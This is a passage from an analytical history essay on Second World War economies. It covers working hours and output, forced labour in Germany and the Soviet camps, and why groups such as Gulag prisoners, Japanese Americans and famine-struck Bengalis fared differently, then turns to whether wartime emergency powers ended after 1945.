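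It is hard to say whether these later cuts increased output. The Industrial Health Research Board, a government research body, compared 21 groups of workers before and after a reduction in hours. Hourly output rose in 15 of them, but the factories had also changed designs and layouts, and the board could not separate the effects. Higher hourly output may also not make up for the lost hours. A factory that cuts its week from 60 hours to 55 needs about 9 per cent more output per hour to produce the same total. Pencavel's curve implies that it would lose 3 or 4 per cent of its weekly output.

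In August 1940 The Spectator's *Hours of Work in War-Time* described a much more encouraging case, in which actual hours had fallen from 58.2 to 51.2 a week while hourly output rose by 39 per cent and total output by 22 per cent. The case was probably not typical, because it came from a group that campaigned for better labour laws, and total output should have fallen over that range according to Pencavel's curve. In July 1944 Clement Attlee, the deputy prime minister, summarised the evidence fairly in Parliament. He said that, except in brief emergencies, men should not do manual work for more than 60 to 65 hours a week or women for more than 55 to 60, but that nobody had shown conclusively that shorter hours than these raised output further (Hansard (1944)).

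The case for the last few hours of rest therefore depended more on health. Over 44 weeks in 1942 and 1943, women in the engineering factories lost an average of 26.6 days to certified sickness, compared with 14.9 in the shell-filling factories and 16.8 in the explosives factories, where the working week was shorter. The jobs and the workers differed too, so hours may explain only part of the gap.

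### When Soviet arms production outran the rest of the economy

In the Soviet Union, the cuts reached the industries that supplied the arms factories. Arms output multiplied after the invasion, while the supply of steel, fuel, power and food collapsed. By 1942, investment no longer covered the wear on machines and buildings, and stocks of goods were falling sharply (Harrison 2008).

An economy can run like this for a while because shortages take time to reduce weapons production. Suppose a tank factory uses 100 tons of steel a month, but the steelworks is short of coal and its workers are short of food, so it can deliver only 80. If the factory has 60 tons in reserve, it can keep working at full speed for three months. It then has to cut production by a fifth, and by more if the steelworks keeps declining. A government that tracks only the monthly number of tanks will see nothing wrong until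 the reserve runs out.

Soviet leaders dealt with such shortages one at a time, through crash programmes, usually after the shortages had become intolerable. But they were linked. Steel needed coal, coal needed trains and miners, and miners needed housing and food. According to Harrison's 1988 article, all of these became as urgent as weapons. It was also getting harder to release more people for the war. According to Harrison's 2005 chapter, output per worker rose far above its peacetime level in the arms industry but fell in the civilian economy, which therefore needed more labour to produce the same amount.

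By the end of 1942, with the new Operations Bureau setting priorities, the leadership had roughly restored the balance between industries. In 1943 and 1944 the shift of resources to the war slowed, and the government let the civilian branches grow along with arms production. By a rough estimate from Harrison's GDP figures, the war effort received more resources in 1944 than in 1942, from a smaller share of a larger economy. It used 61 per cent of an output worth $274 billion in 1942, or about $167 billion, and 53 per cent of $362 billion in 1944, or about $192 billion.

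Military success and Allied aid, as well as planning, contributed to this recovery. But the government would have struggled to use recaptured mines or imported supplies if it had kept depriving the railways and power stations of labour and materials.

### Forced workers in Germany

By the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war were working in Germany, many under compulsion. Employers' estimates of their output varied widely. Western workers and many Soviet civilians in factories had output fairly close to that of German workers. Soviet prisoners in the coal mines often produced about half as much as German miners, and concentration-camp prisoners usually produced half as much as German workers or less. These estimates are rough because foreigners often got the worst jobs and had little training for them.

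When the chemical company IG Farben planned its factory at Auschwitz in 1941, it expected prisoners to produce about 75 per cent as much as German workers. They produced far less because they were hungry, guards beat them, and for a long time they had to travel several miles to the site. The company paid the SS a daily fee for each prisoner and could exchange those who became too weak to work. It therefore had little financial reason to keep any particular prisoner healthy, even though better-fed prisoners would have built the factory faster.

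Hunger reduces work so sharply because the body uses most of a small ration just to stay alive. Suppose a man needs 1,800 calories a day before he does any work. On 2,200 calories he has 400 left for his job, and on 2,600 he has 800, so an 18 per cent increase in food doubles the energy he can spend on work. He can work harder than his ration allows for a time, but only by losing weight.

Early in 1942 German firms, including the steel and arms maker Krupp, complained that Soviet workers were too hungry to work. The authorities later raised their rations, though not to the German level, and employers reported better output. The workers were also gaining experience, so food may not explain all of the improvement. More direct evidence comes from the German physiologists Heinrich Kraut and Erich Müller, who reported after the war that labourers moved more material per hour when they got more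 food. When the researchers offered cigarettes as a reward, the men worked faster still but lost weight.

Some German employers avoided the cost of extra food by taking food from workers with low output and giving it to those with high output. This rewarded effort but further weakened the weakest workers, much as the Soviet government did when it cut the rations of workers who missed their targets.

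Despite their low productivity, forced labourers allowed Germany to produce more weapons than it could have without them. A hundred prisoners who each did half a normal day's work could replace 50 German workers, whom the army could then conscript. Germany would probably have produced even more weapons if it had fed and treated the same people properly.

### Which sacrifices paid

Some cuts in welfare clearly increased the output of weapons. When car makers stopped building private cars, they freed steel, machines and skilled workers for weapons production, and nobody became too weak to work as a result. Longer hours could also increase output. On Pencavel's curve, working 56 hours instead of 49 raises weekly output by about 11 per cent.

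Other cuts to welfare neither raised nor lowered output. The clearest example is lengthening the work week from 56 hours to 70, at least for the workers in Vernon's records. A government that cared only about winning would have had no reason to demand those 14 hours, yet British ministries demanded them in 1940 and tolerated them for years afterwards. Officials could see the extra hours on a timesheet, while the lower output per hour was harder to notice. They could have protected welfare in this range without hurting the war effort, but only if they knew where the range began.

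Cuts to welfare lowered output when they took something that production depended on, such as a worker's strength or a steelworks' coal. A 70-hour week produced less than a 63-hour one, and a starving prisoner produced less than one who had enough to eat. The same cut could help at first and do harm later. In June 1940, a 72-hour week probably gave Britain more weapons for a few weeks, when it needed them most. Bevin saw a lasting need for such bursts in aircraft factories because, as he explained in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Sunday Work*, a change of model interrupted production and workers then had to work as hard as they could to catch up.

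### Hunger and Soviet victory

The Soviet record shows that a government determined to win does not always end up treating its people decently, despite what these findings could suggest. When the leadership restored the balance of the economy in 1943, it put resources back into machines and buildings before households. According to Harrison's 2005 chapter, this recovery in investment squeezed household consumption even further than in 1942. Coal and transport recovered because arms factories needed them, but many of the people who worked in those factories still did not get enough to eat.

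Coercion may also have helped keep the army supplied. Stalin's collective farms stopped peasants from holding back grain the way they had in the First World War. Harrison estimates in his 2008 chapter that the government took a larger share of the grain in every year from 1941 than it had in 1940, and a larger share of the meat in every year from 1942. He credits this with protecting food supplies for soldiers, arms workers and the towns, although many defence workers still starved.

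Hunger among peasants could eventually reduce the harvest, but it did not immediately stop tank production. Harrison thinks that at the midpoint of the war, at least 2,000 civilians were dying prematurely on an average day, many of them children, pensioners or labour-camp prisoners. The government could lose many of these people without weapons output falling immediately.

Even so, it would be wrong to credit the victory to hunger. Soviet factories had moved to mass production before the war, and by 1943 they were making weapons at about three-fifths of the 1940 cost per unit, largely because each one took fewer hours of work. Collectivisation had also badly damaged the farms that later fed the army. Peasants had lost many of their horses and other livestock, and millions of people had died in the famine of the early 1930s. A less brutal system might have started the war with more food and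 more people willing to defend it, but it might also have struggled to get grain to the towns once the factories had nothing to sell the peasants. There is no good way to tell how much Soviet output depended on brutality.

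## Which explanation fits the cases that separate them?

A British coal miner in 1943 did work the government badly needed, lived in a rich country, belonged to a union that could stop production, and counted as a full member of the nation at war. Need, wealth, power to refuse and membership all predict that the miner would do fairly well. A villager in occupied Ukraine had none of these advantages, and all four explanations predict the suffering that followed. The four agree about most people in wartime, so most cases can't show which explanation is right. Better tests are groups that had some advantages and lacked others. Hayek's view makes no prediction about these groups, because it concerns how long an emergency lasts rather than who does best during it.

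### Prisoners in the Soviet camps

The Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps, turned to war production almost at once. Its prisoners mined coal, built railways and aircraft factories, and made 35.8 million hand grenades. By 1944 the camps had also hired out more than 900,000 prisoners to other branches of government. The country was desperately short of workers. Haynes cites an estimate that in 1943 the economy received only a little over half of the civilians the state had mobilised for work.

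Yet one in four inmates of the camps and the smaller penal colonies died in 1942, and just over one in five in 1943, according to Barnes in *All for the Front, All for Victory!*. In the worst months of 1942, they were dying at an annual rate of 35 per cent. Camp officials recorded 822,418 deaths from January 1941 to January 1945. Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, gives a ministry figure of 1,005,000 for 1941 to 1945 as a whole.

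Both figures are too low, because the camps released many prisoners who were about to die. Staff called this "unloading", and according to the Hoover Institution, a commission first checked that the prisoner was incurably ill and could not return to work. Nakonechnyi (2020), in *'Factory of invalids'*, estimates that the camps released about a million invalids between 1930 and 1955, with the numbers rising during war and famine. Of these, an estimated 800,000 to 850,000 died as a result of their imprisonment but were not counted in the camps' death statistics.

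The need for labour should have protected Gulag prisoners, but it did very little for them. Their low output could explain this, but hunger was one reason they produced so little. The head of the Gulag admitted in 1941 that a typical prisoner produced half as much as a free worker, and Barnes calculates that prisoners made up 3 per cent of the civilian workforce but produced 1.9 per cent of national output. Their average food intake fell by at least 30 per cent during the war, and by Khlevnyuk's figures about a fifth of camp inmates were sick between 1942 and 1944. Usefulness could even count against a prisoner, because the medical commissions released people only once they could no longer work.

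Poverty explains the timing of deaths in the camps well. They peaked when food was shortest throughout the country, and in most peacetime years the official death rate was a small fraction of the 1942 figure. Poverty does not explain why prisoners had low priority for food. Barnes points out that they were also least able to find food outside official channels. A free worker could grow potatoes, or hide from the police with a factory director's help, but a prisoner who refused to work could lose most of a day's bread or get a longer sentence.

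The releases to the army provide a test of the membership explanation. Barnes reports that more than a million prisoners convicted of lesser offences left to join the Red Army, though Khlevnyuk's figures for early releases up to 1943 total only 577,000. Prisoners convicted of "counter-revolutionary" crimes had to stay, however fit they were. The state evidently sorted prisoners by whether it regarded them as enemies. It may also have had a practical reason for the rule, fearing that people it had treated so badly would use their rifles against it.

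Stalin's government had put politics before labour in peacetime too. Khlevnyuk notes in *The Economy of the Gulag* that the state executed many able-bodied skilled workers in 1937 and 1938, even though the camps' own projects lacked such workers. He found no document in which the secret police proposed arresting more people to fill vacancies. The camps exploited prisoners' labour, but the state apparently did not arrest people because it was short of workers.

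### Foreign workers in Germany

Germany brought about 13.5 million foreigners to work there during the war, and at most a fifth of them came voluntarily. Their treatment varied by nationality even when they did similar jobs (Spoerer 2010, *Forced Labor in the Third Reich*). Civilian workers from western Europe were in principle entitled to full German wages, and a skilled one took home about 40 to 50 marks a week. Poles and Soviet civilians had the same gross wage on paper, but special taxes and a charge for board and lodging left them with a few marks or only small change.

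Polish and Soviet workers had to wear badges so that shops, restaurants and trams could turn them away. They had no ration cards of their own and got less food of worse quality. After the war, the doctor in charge of the workers' camps at the arms maker Krupp stated that Germans on the heaviest work received 5,000 calories a day and eastern workers in comparable jobs 2,000 (FCIT, *Conditions of Deportation & Slave Labor*). In a March 1942 letter held by the Mazal Library, a Krupp foreman complained of "quite a struggle" with camp staff to get any food for his Russian workers.

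German industry needed both groups, and both lived in the same country, so neither need nor national wealth explains the difference. Nazi racial doctrine, which ranked Dutch and Scandinavian people near the top and Poles and Russians near the bottom, is the obvious explanation. But the French and the Dutch, unlike the Poles, also had a national administration that Germany wanted to keep working with it. When Germany demanded French workers, the Vichy government set up its own compulsory labour service and won exemptions for groups such as married men, farmers and policemen. In Poland and the occupied Soviet Union, German police surrounded villages and cinemas and took anyone without proof of a job.

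Some nationalities help to separate race from bargaining power. Slovaks and Croats were Slavs, but their governments were allied with Germany, which had to recruit them under formal agreements and let them go home. *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime* (Spoerer, 2002) classes foreign workers by whether they could leave, whether they could complain and how likely they were to survive. It counts Italian civilians as privileged until Italy surrendered to the Allies in September 1943. Germany then disarmed and deported hundreds of thousands of Italian soldiers, who went as hungry as the Soviet workers. The Italians' supposed race had not changed, and German industry needed workers more than before. They had lost the protection of an allied government, but many Germans also now saw them as traitors, so their membership in a broader sense had changed too.

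By 1944 the regime had learned that better food and pay raised output by more than they cost. It brought eastern workers' wages into line with those of Poles that March and raised their rations in August. The argument from need predicts these changes, but two years earlier. It is unclear how much the workers' lives improved. Most knew nothing of the new rules and had nobody to complain to, and employers and corrupt kitchen staff could ignore the rules. Even when the government wanted to feed these workers better, they probably lost some of the food because they had no power to insist on it.

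The treatment of pregnant women shows again how the need for labour could hurt people. At first the authorities sent pregnant Polish and Soviet workers home. In late 1942, having noticed that women were becoming pregnant in order to leave, they stopped sending them home and pressed or forced many to have abortions. They took many babies from their mothers and put them in homes that often had too little milk. The reported death rate in these homes was 25 to 50 per cent, according to Spoerer.

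### British children and pensioners

British babies were no more use to war production than the babies in those homes, but the British government subsidised their milk and continued to as shipping grew scarcer. The argument from need can explain this, because the government could expect the children to be useful eventually and their parents already were. Old people are harder to explain this way. In 1940 Parliament created supplementary pensions for those who could not live on the basic pension, and more than a million people were soon drawing them. Pensioners had the same basic food ration as other adults, and in December 1944 the Ministry of Food gave everyone over 70 a little extra tea.

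Nobody can have expected the tea to increase aircraft production. The place old people held in British society explains the pensions and the tea more naturally than concern for morale does, though morale may have played a part. Old people also had votes. There was no general election until 1945, but MPs had pressed for better pensions before the war and could keep doing so during it.

Wealth mattered as well. Soviet pensioners were citizens too, but many starved because a government with too little food for its arms workers had almost none to spare for people past working age. Britain had enough food to keep its old people alive without going short of weapons. But having enough food did not guarantee that a country would feed everyone. Germany fed its own civilians adequately for most of the war while doctors starved patients in its asylums. The British case therefore supports wealth and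 membership together as causes. Votes may be a third, but their effect can't be separated from that of membership in this case.

### Japanese Americans

In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army used it to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, without charges or individual hearings. About two-thirds were American citizens. Most spent between one and three years in guarded camps inland, and many lost their farms, shops and homes.

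The United States was the richest country in the war, and its wealth gave some protection to the Japanese Americans it imprisoned. The camps were bleak, but the inmates had food, schools and medical care, and nothing like the mass death of the Gulag occurred. Neither the country's wealth nor their own economic value kept Japanese Americans on the mainland free. Japanese American farmers grew a large share of California's vegetables, and some white growers wanted them gone because they were successful competitors.

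In Hawaii, the value of workers of Japanese descent did affect how the army treated them. People of Japanese descent made up more than a third of the population, including most of the carpenters and many of the farm workers, and the islands could hardly have functioned without them. The army detained fewer than 2,000. Hawaii was also much closer to Japan and had already been attacked, so a real fear of sabotage should have led to more detention there than in California. The comparison is good but imperfect evidence that need explains the difference, because Hawaii was also under martial law, which gave the army other means of control, and had a longer history of different peoples living together.

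The government loosened confinement in the camps when it wanted inmates' labour or military service. About 10,000 inmates left temporarily in 1942 to help with the harvest in western states that were short of farm workers. The army began accepting Japanese American volunteers in 1943 and conscripting men from the camps in 1944.

The courts stayed open throughout. In December 1944 the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the conviction of Fred Korematsu, a California-born welder who had refused to leave his home area. The majority accepted the army's judgement that it could not quickly separate the loyal from the disloyal. On the same day, in a case brought by Mitsuye Endo, all nine justices held that the government could not go on detaining a citizen whose loyalty it did not dispute. The government had announced the end of the general exclusion a day earlier. The Endo case probably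 hastened that announcement, but the removals had begun nearly three years before.

The outcome is further evidence against relying on judges alone. It does less damage to a broader version of the argument about power, since Japanese Americans had very little power. American law barred Japanese immigrants from citizenship, so the older generation could not vote. Italian immigrants had millions of relatives who could vote, and in October 1942, a few weeks before the congressional elections, the government lifted the restrictions on some 600,000 Italians without citizenship. Voters could also make matters worse. Officials discussed ending the exclusion of Japanese Americans in the spring of 1944, but Roosevelt waited until after the November election.

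Membership fits the case best. The army treated Japanese ancestry as evidence of disloyalty but dealt with people of German and Italian descent mostly as individuals. Racial hostility was also the reason for the citizenship law that kept Japanese immigrants from voting, so their lack of power was partly a result of exclusion.

### Black American war workers

Black Americans also faced legal and social exclusion, but in June 1941 they won a concession. Defence factories were expanding fast but hiring very few Black workers, and in 1940 the aircraft industry had only about 240 in a workforce of more than 100,000. A. Philip Randolph, who led the union of railway sleeping-car porters, threatened to bring 100,000 Black marchers to Washington on 1 July. Roosevelt failed to talk him out of it, and on 25 June he signed Executive Order 8802, which banned discrimination in defence industries and government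 employment and set up a committee to investigate complaints. Randolph then called off the march.

When Roosevelt acted, the country was not yet at war and still had millions of unemployed white workers, so employers had no pressing need for Black labour. He had also known about the discrimination for months. The threat of the march best explains why he acted that week. He wanted to avoid a public display of racial injustice, and possibly violence, while he was asking Americans to defend democracy. Randolph had also demanded an end to segregation in the armed forces, but Roosevelt refused.

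The order's effect is harder to judge. Black workers held about 3 per cent of jobs in war production in early 1942 and about 8 per cent by the end of 1944. By then firms were running out of white workers, which would have opened many jobs without any order. The committee had a small staff and could not fine anyone, and some railways and southern employers openly defied it. But the economist William Collins concluded in 2001 that it did help Black workers into war industries outside the South, so the order and the labour shortage probably both contributed.

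In Philadelphia in August 1944, enforcing the government's rule against job discrimination also helped war production. White transport workers went on strike because the company had begun to train eight Black employees to drive trams, and thousands of people could not get to their war jobs. Roosevelt sent in the army, which ended the strike within a week and protected the new drivers. He sent troops because the strike was stopping war production rather than to enforce the rule, so a Black worker shut out of a less important factory could not expect the same help.

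### Bengal in 1943

While British families drew their rations, famine struck Bengal, then a province of British India with about 60 million people. Broadberry and Harrison put deaths from the war's famines in Bengal, Henan and Java at between 3 and 5 per cent of the population, which for Bengal means roughly 1.8 to 3 million people. Bengal's troubles had begun in 1942, when Japan conquered Burma, which had supplied some of Bengal's rice. Fearing an invasion, British officials removed rice stocks and tens of thousands of boats from the coast, which hurt fishing and trade. A cyclone struck in October, and a fungus damaged the winter rice crop. Other Indian provinces restricted grain exports.

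Amartya Sen's *Poverty and Famines* (1981) argues that the main cause of the 1943 Bengal famine was that many people could no longer afford food, rather than a lack of it. Sen estimates that Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But military spending had pushed up prices, and rice in Calcutta rose from about 14 rupees a maund (82 pounds) in December 1942 to 37 in August 1943. A labourer whose wages rose by a quarter over those months could buy less than half as much rice as before. Farm labourers, fishermen and village craftsmen, who had to buy their rice, died in the largest numbers. Meanwhile, officials and employers supplied Calcutta's war workers with cheap food.

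Cormac Ó Gráda, a historian of famines, thinks Sen relied too much on unreliable harvest statistics. Officials in 1943 blamed hoarders and insisted there was enough rice, but when they searched for hidden stocks they found little. Ó Gráda concludes that the shortage was real and that the authorities could have relieved it with imports. In his view they lacked the political will to take food and ships from the war effort. He and Sen disagree about the harvest, but both reject the idea that bad weather made mass death unavoidable.

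The argument about imports is mostly about shipping. In January 1943 Churchill cut sailings to the Indian Ocean by more than half, largely to rebuild stocks in Britain. That summer the government of India asked for 500,000 tons of grain, enough to give about three million people a pound a day for a year. In August the War Cabinet offered about 150,000 tons. By the usual figures, Britain imported more than 26 million tons of goods other than oil in 1943, although a ton carried to Calcutta did not require the same amount of shipping as a ton carried to Liverpool.

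The historian Arthur Herman argues that the famine would have been worse without Churchill. He blames it on the loss of Burma and failures by officials in India, and stresses that the Allies needed ships for the invasions of Italy and France. Defenders of British policy also point out that about 900,000 tons of grain reached India between August 1943 and the end of 1944, and that Churchill asked Roosevelt for American ships in April 1944, but Roosevelt refused. These are fair points about 1944, but they do less to excuse the decisions of early and mid-1943, when shipments would have saved the most lives. Ministers also used some ships to build up British reserves, not to supply the invasions.

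The famine fits several explanations. Calcutta's factory workers, who were useful to the war, ate, while landless villagers, who were less useful, starved. Bengalis also had little power over the ministers who allocated ships. They could not vote in British elections, and the leaders of the Indian National Congress, the main independence party, had been in prison since August 1942. Relief grew after a Calcutta newspaper, *The Statesman*, published photographs of the dying in August 1943 despite official reluctance, which suggests that publicity could partly substitute for a vote.

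Direct evidence also supports the membership explanation. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill considered the starvation of underfed Bengalis less serious than that of Greeks. The Allies had been letting relief grain through their blockade to occupied Greece since 1942, although the comparison is imperfect because Greece was much smaller and neutral Sweden provided the ships. Poverty made Bengal vulnerable, but the empire as a whole was rich, so poverty is the full explanation only if Britain owed Bengal no share of that wealth.

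### How the explanations compare

| Case | Need | Wealth | Power to refuse | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulag prisoners, a quarter of whom died in 1942 | Mostly fails, since the state used their labour | Fits the timing, but not their place at the bottom | Fits | Fits for political prisoners, less clearly for others |
| Western workers in Germany, treated better than eastern ones | Fails until 1944 | Fails, since both groups lived in Germany | Fits, through their governments | Fits, apart from Slavs from allied countries |
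| British children and old people, fed throughout | Weak for old people, unless morale counts | Fits | Partly fits, through votes | Fits |
| Japanese Americans, interned but fed | Fits Hawaii, fails on the west coast | Fits food, fails on liberty | Fits their lack of votes, but open courts did not save them | Fits |
| Black American workers, admitted to more war jobs | Fits from 1942, but not the order of 1941 | Does not explain the change | Fits the order of 1941 | Fails to predict the gain |
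| Rural Bengal, where 2 million or more may have died | Fits, since war workers ate first | Partly fits, as a poor province of a rich empire | Fits | Fits |

Power to refuse and membership fit the cases in the table best, and need fits them worst. This ranking doesn't show how well each explanation works in general, because the six cases were chosen for looking puzzling, many of them because a government mistreated people it could have used. A random sample of wartime groups would include far more munitions workers, and the argument from need easily explains their extra food.

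The entries also depend on how broadly one reads each explanation. Power to refuse looks strong partly because it can mean a vote, a union, a threatened march or an allied government. If it meant only courts and parliaments, it would fail to explain the cases of Black workers in 1941 and the foreign workers. Membership can also stretch from race to citizenship to political loyalty, until any group that suffered counts as not belonging.

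Power and membership also affect each other. Governments often take votes and organisations away from people they have already decided to exclude, and it is easier to exclude people who have neither. Six cases cannot show which came first, especially when the countries also differed in wealth, danger and type of government. Changes within one group are more informative because fewer things vary. Italians in Germany lost their allied government in 1943 and soon went hungry. Eastern workers were officially granted better rations in 1944 but given no means of claiming them. Other things were changing at the same time, though, as Germany was losing the war and running out of workers and food.

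## Did the emergency powers end?

Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan in September, which removed the reason governments had given for controlling food, prices and jobs. Hayek's exception for temporary disasters depends on such controls ending afterwards. Many did end, but some lasted for another decade, and a few are still in use.

### Two claims about what wars leave behind

Robert Higgs's ratchet claim, set out in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), is that governments never return all the power they take in a crisis. As Coyne describes the process in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, government grows at its normal pace until a crisis leads the public to demand action. Its powers then expand, peak and shrink, but remain greater than they would have been without the crisis.

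The ratchet is the difference between spending after the war and what spending would have been without it. Suppose government spends 10 per cent of national income before a war and would have been spending 12 per cent ten years later anyway. The war pushes spending to 45 per cent, and it then settles at 17 per cent. The ratchet accounts for five of the seven percentage points added since before the war, but nobody can observe the 12 per cent directly.

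Higgs cares more about powers than budgets. In an essay published by the Independent Institute, he points out that a government may create a power in one decade and spend heavily under it in a later one. For example, Congress set up old-age pensions in 1935. They cost $4.3 billion in 1955 and were expected to cost $218 billion in 1990.

*The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (Peacock and Wiseman, 1961) found that British government spending rose from 9 per cent of national product in 1890 to 37 per cent in 1955, mostly in jumps around the two world wars. Peacock and Wiseman argue that voters normally have a fairly fixed idea of how much tax is tolerable, which stops governments from spending as much as they would like. A war makes people accept higher taxes, and they stay used to them afterwards. War also draws attention to problems such as bad housing and poor health. Peacock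 and Wiseman call the resulting jump in spending the displacement effect.

Higgs's argument would be weaker if government powers returned to their prewar trend after the war, or if countries that stayed out of the war expanded their governments just as much. Peacock and Wiseman's would be weaker if the jumps in spending came only from costs the war left behind, such as pensions and interest on the national debt. They still found jumps after removing those costs and peacetime defence spending.

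The American figures are weaker on the same test. Federal spending rose from 10 per cent of national product in 1939 to 15 per cent in 1949, according to FEE's *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999). But most of the 1949 budget went on defence, foreign aid, veterans and interest on the debt.

In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen notes that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the rich world. The comparison is imperfect because neutral Sweden also rationed food and raised taxes to rearm. But much of the growth in Sweden's government spending came in the 1960s and 1970s, which is late for an effect of the war.

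Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, used Swedish and British data from the early nineteenth century onward to test a version of the ratchet in which government spending responds differently to booms and recessions, so that its share of income keeps rising. They found some evidence of this in Britain after 1948, but it came from spending growing fast in good years, and they concluded that the ratchet was not a general cause of government growth. *The Displacement Hypothesis and Government Spending in the United Kingdom*, which uses data from 1836 onward, was more favourable and found four occasions when displacement may have occurred.

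Neither test is much evidence of whether the emergency powers ended. A ban on strikes costs the government almost nothing, so repealing it would hardly change the spending figures. The dates when particular powers ended are better evidence.

| Power | Began | Ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US allotments of steel, copper and aluminium | 1943 | September 1945 | Officials withdrew them within weeks of victory |
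| US general price control | 1942 | November 1946 | Lapsed in June 1946, returned in July, then ended for most goods |
| US federal rent control | 1942 | 1953 in most places | Congress renewed it several times |
| US income tax withholding | 1943 | Still in force | Became the normal way to collect the tax |
| British food rationing | January 1940 | July 1954 | Ended food by food, with meat last |
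| British identity cards | September 1939 | February 1952 | A new government abolished them |
| British ban on most strikes (Order 1305) | July 1940 | August 1951 | Withdrawn after prosecutions failed |
| Soviet criminal penalties for leaving a war industry | December 1941 | By 1948 | Withdrawn in stages |
| Soviet criminal penalties for leaving any job | June 1940 | April 1956 | Eased in 1951, repealed three years after Stalin's death |

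### How American price control ended

The United States dismantled its war economy quickly. Higgs himself reports that the "overwhelming mass" of controls had gone by 1947. The armed forces and defence industries employed 39 per cent of the labour force in the 1945 fiscal year and 5 per cent two years later, which was still about three times the 1940 share.

Price control was harder to remove, because households had large wartime savings and shops had little to sell. The law would expire on 30 June 1946 unless Congress and President Truman agreed to renew it. Producers and retailers lobbied against renewal. In polls that spring, most Americans wanted to keep price control, but its supporters were less well organised.

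Congress passed a weak extension of price controls, and Truman vetoed it the day before the old law ran out. In his message (Truman Library, 1946), he called the bill a choice "between inflation with a statute and inflation without one". Food prices rose by 14 per cent in less than a month, according to Nuremberg.media's *US Congress Reinstates Office of Price Administration* (2021). On 25 July Truman reluctantly signed a second bill, which he told Congress was the best it would pass. The act (FRASER, 1946) was meant to end general price control by the middle of 1947. Time reported that a new board put meat back under control but left dairy products and most grains uncontrolled.

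By then many sellers expected the controls to end soon, which made them less effective. A rancher who can sell a steer for $150 today but expects $200 once controls end has good reason to keep it in the field. Meat disappeared from the shops, and Truman lifted price controls on it in October. In November the Republicans won both houses of Congress. *Cabinet Meeting, November 8, 1946* (1946), a set of notes in the Truman Library, records Treasury Secretary John Snyder telling colleagues that people expected Congress to throw out price controls and that business was "bogged down" waiting for it. He thought that keeping the controls would lose three to five months of production.

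Truman ended nearly all price and wage controls the next day, keeping only those on rents, sugar and rice. *Decontrol in U.S.A* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, suggested that he might have done the same if the elections had gone the other way, because price control had been decaying since the end of the war or earlier. That may be right, but Snyder's remarks suggest that the election result at least hurried the decision.

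The powers to ration and allocate goods survived the lapse in June because they rested on a different law, as Truman noted in *Executive Order 9745* (1946). The government's power to rank orders was due to expire the following March, except for building materials, according to a statement in the American Presidency Project. Each power therefore had to be extended separately, and most were not extended.

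Higgs could point out that the government soon resumed some of these powers. During the Korean War it again controlled prices and allotted metals. According to FEE, the Espionage Act of 1917 also remained in force after World War I, and the government used it during World War II to bar scores of newspapers from the mail. Officials who have run a control once know how to run it again, even if the law behind it has lapsed.

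### Why Britain took nine years

British controls tightened after victory. The government rationed bread from July 1946 to July 1948, which it had never done during the war. The United States had stopped Lend-Lease in August 1945, and Britain had too few dollars to pay for all the food it wanted. Grain was scarce around the world, and Britain was also helping to feed the part of Germany it occupied.

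Broadberry suggests that British planners underrated the market economy they had inherited, and asks whether the country also learned the lessons of wartime planning too well. On this view, officials came to distrust markets because wartime controls had seemed to work and because they remembered the mass unemployment of the 1930s. He cites meat rationing as perhaps the most extreme result. He and the economist Nicholas Crafts argue that nationalisation and weak competition between firms held back British productivity until the 1980s.

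Broadberry presents this as a possibility. The shortage of dollars explains rationing in 1946 well enough, but it is a weaker explanation for 1953. West Germany was poorer and had suffered far more damage, yet it ended food rationing in 1950. It had scrapped many price controls and introduced a new currency in June 1948, and goods that sellers had been holding back appeared in the shops almost at once. Britain's delay was therefore partly a choice. Many Labour ministers thought rationing fairer than letting prices decide who ate meat, and rearmament for the Korean War put new pressure on supplies. The effect on productivity is much harder to establish, because so much else about the British economy changed over those 30 years.

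### Powers that governments kept for new purposes

British identity cards began as a way to organise conscription, security and rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the records. That December a policeman in north London stopped a motorist, Clarence Willcock, and asked for his card. Willcock refused, and a court convicted him. His appeal failed in 1951 because the registration act was to last until the government formally declared the emergency over, which had not happened. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for routinely using a wartime security law. The Conservatives abolished the cards a few months after winning the 1951 election.

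Labour ministers kept Order 1305 because strikes now threatened exports and recovery instead of arms production. Union leaders accepted this until the government prosecuted gas workers in 1950 and dockers in 1951. The case against the dockers collapsed amid protests, and the government withdrew the order that summer. In 1945 Parliament had also renewed many economic controls for five years, and in 1947 it allowed ministers to use them to raise productivity and exports.

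Tax withholding has lasted longest. Americans used to pay each year's income tax the following year. In 1943 Congress required employers to deduct it from each paycheck, and cancelled most of one year's tax so that nobody had to pay for two years at once. The number of tax returns grew from 15 million in 1940 to 50 million in 1945. Congress cut tax rates after the war but kept withholding, which made it much easier to tax ordinary wages in peacetime. Milton Friedman, who helped design withholding at the Treasury, later regretted that it had made a larger government possible.

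Tax withholding fits both claims well. Identity cards and Order 1305 lasted for about six years after the war, which fits the ratchet claim. Their eventual end counts against it, unless the claim is only that emergency powers end late.

### What voters wanted to keep

Many tenants had good reason to support rent control. Congress kept it for years after freeing other prices, and some cities and states continued it under their own laws. In Britain, voters elected a Labour government in 1945 that promised to keep using the state for housing, health and jobs. The Conservatives campaigned against controls in 1950 and 1951, and Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska argues that discontent with austerity, especially among women, helped the party return to power. It ended rationing but kept the National Health Service.

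A programme that survives several free elections is weak evidence that officials are clinging to power. Higgs replies that a crisis changes what people want from government. After victory, many Americans believed that a state able to win a world war could also prevent unemployment, and in 1946 Congress made the federal government responsible for promoting employment. Peacock and Wiseman describe a similar change but see it partly as learning, because people had discovered during the war how badly some of their neighbours lived. Both accounts predict that voters will support a larger state, so election results cannot show whether they learned from the war or were misled by it.

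### Soviet peace without relief

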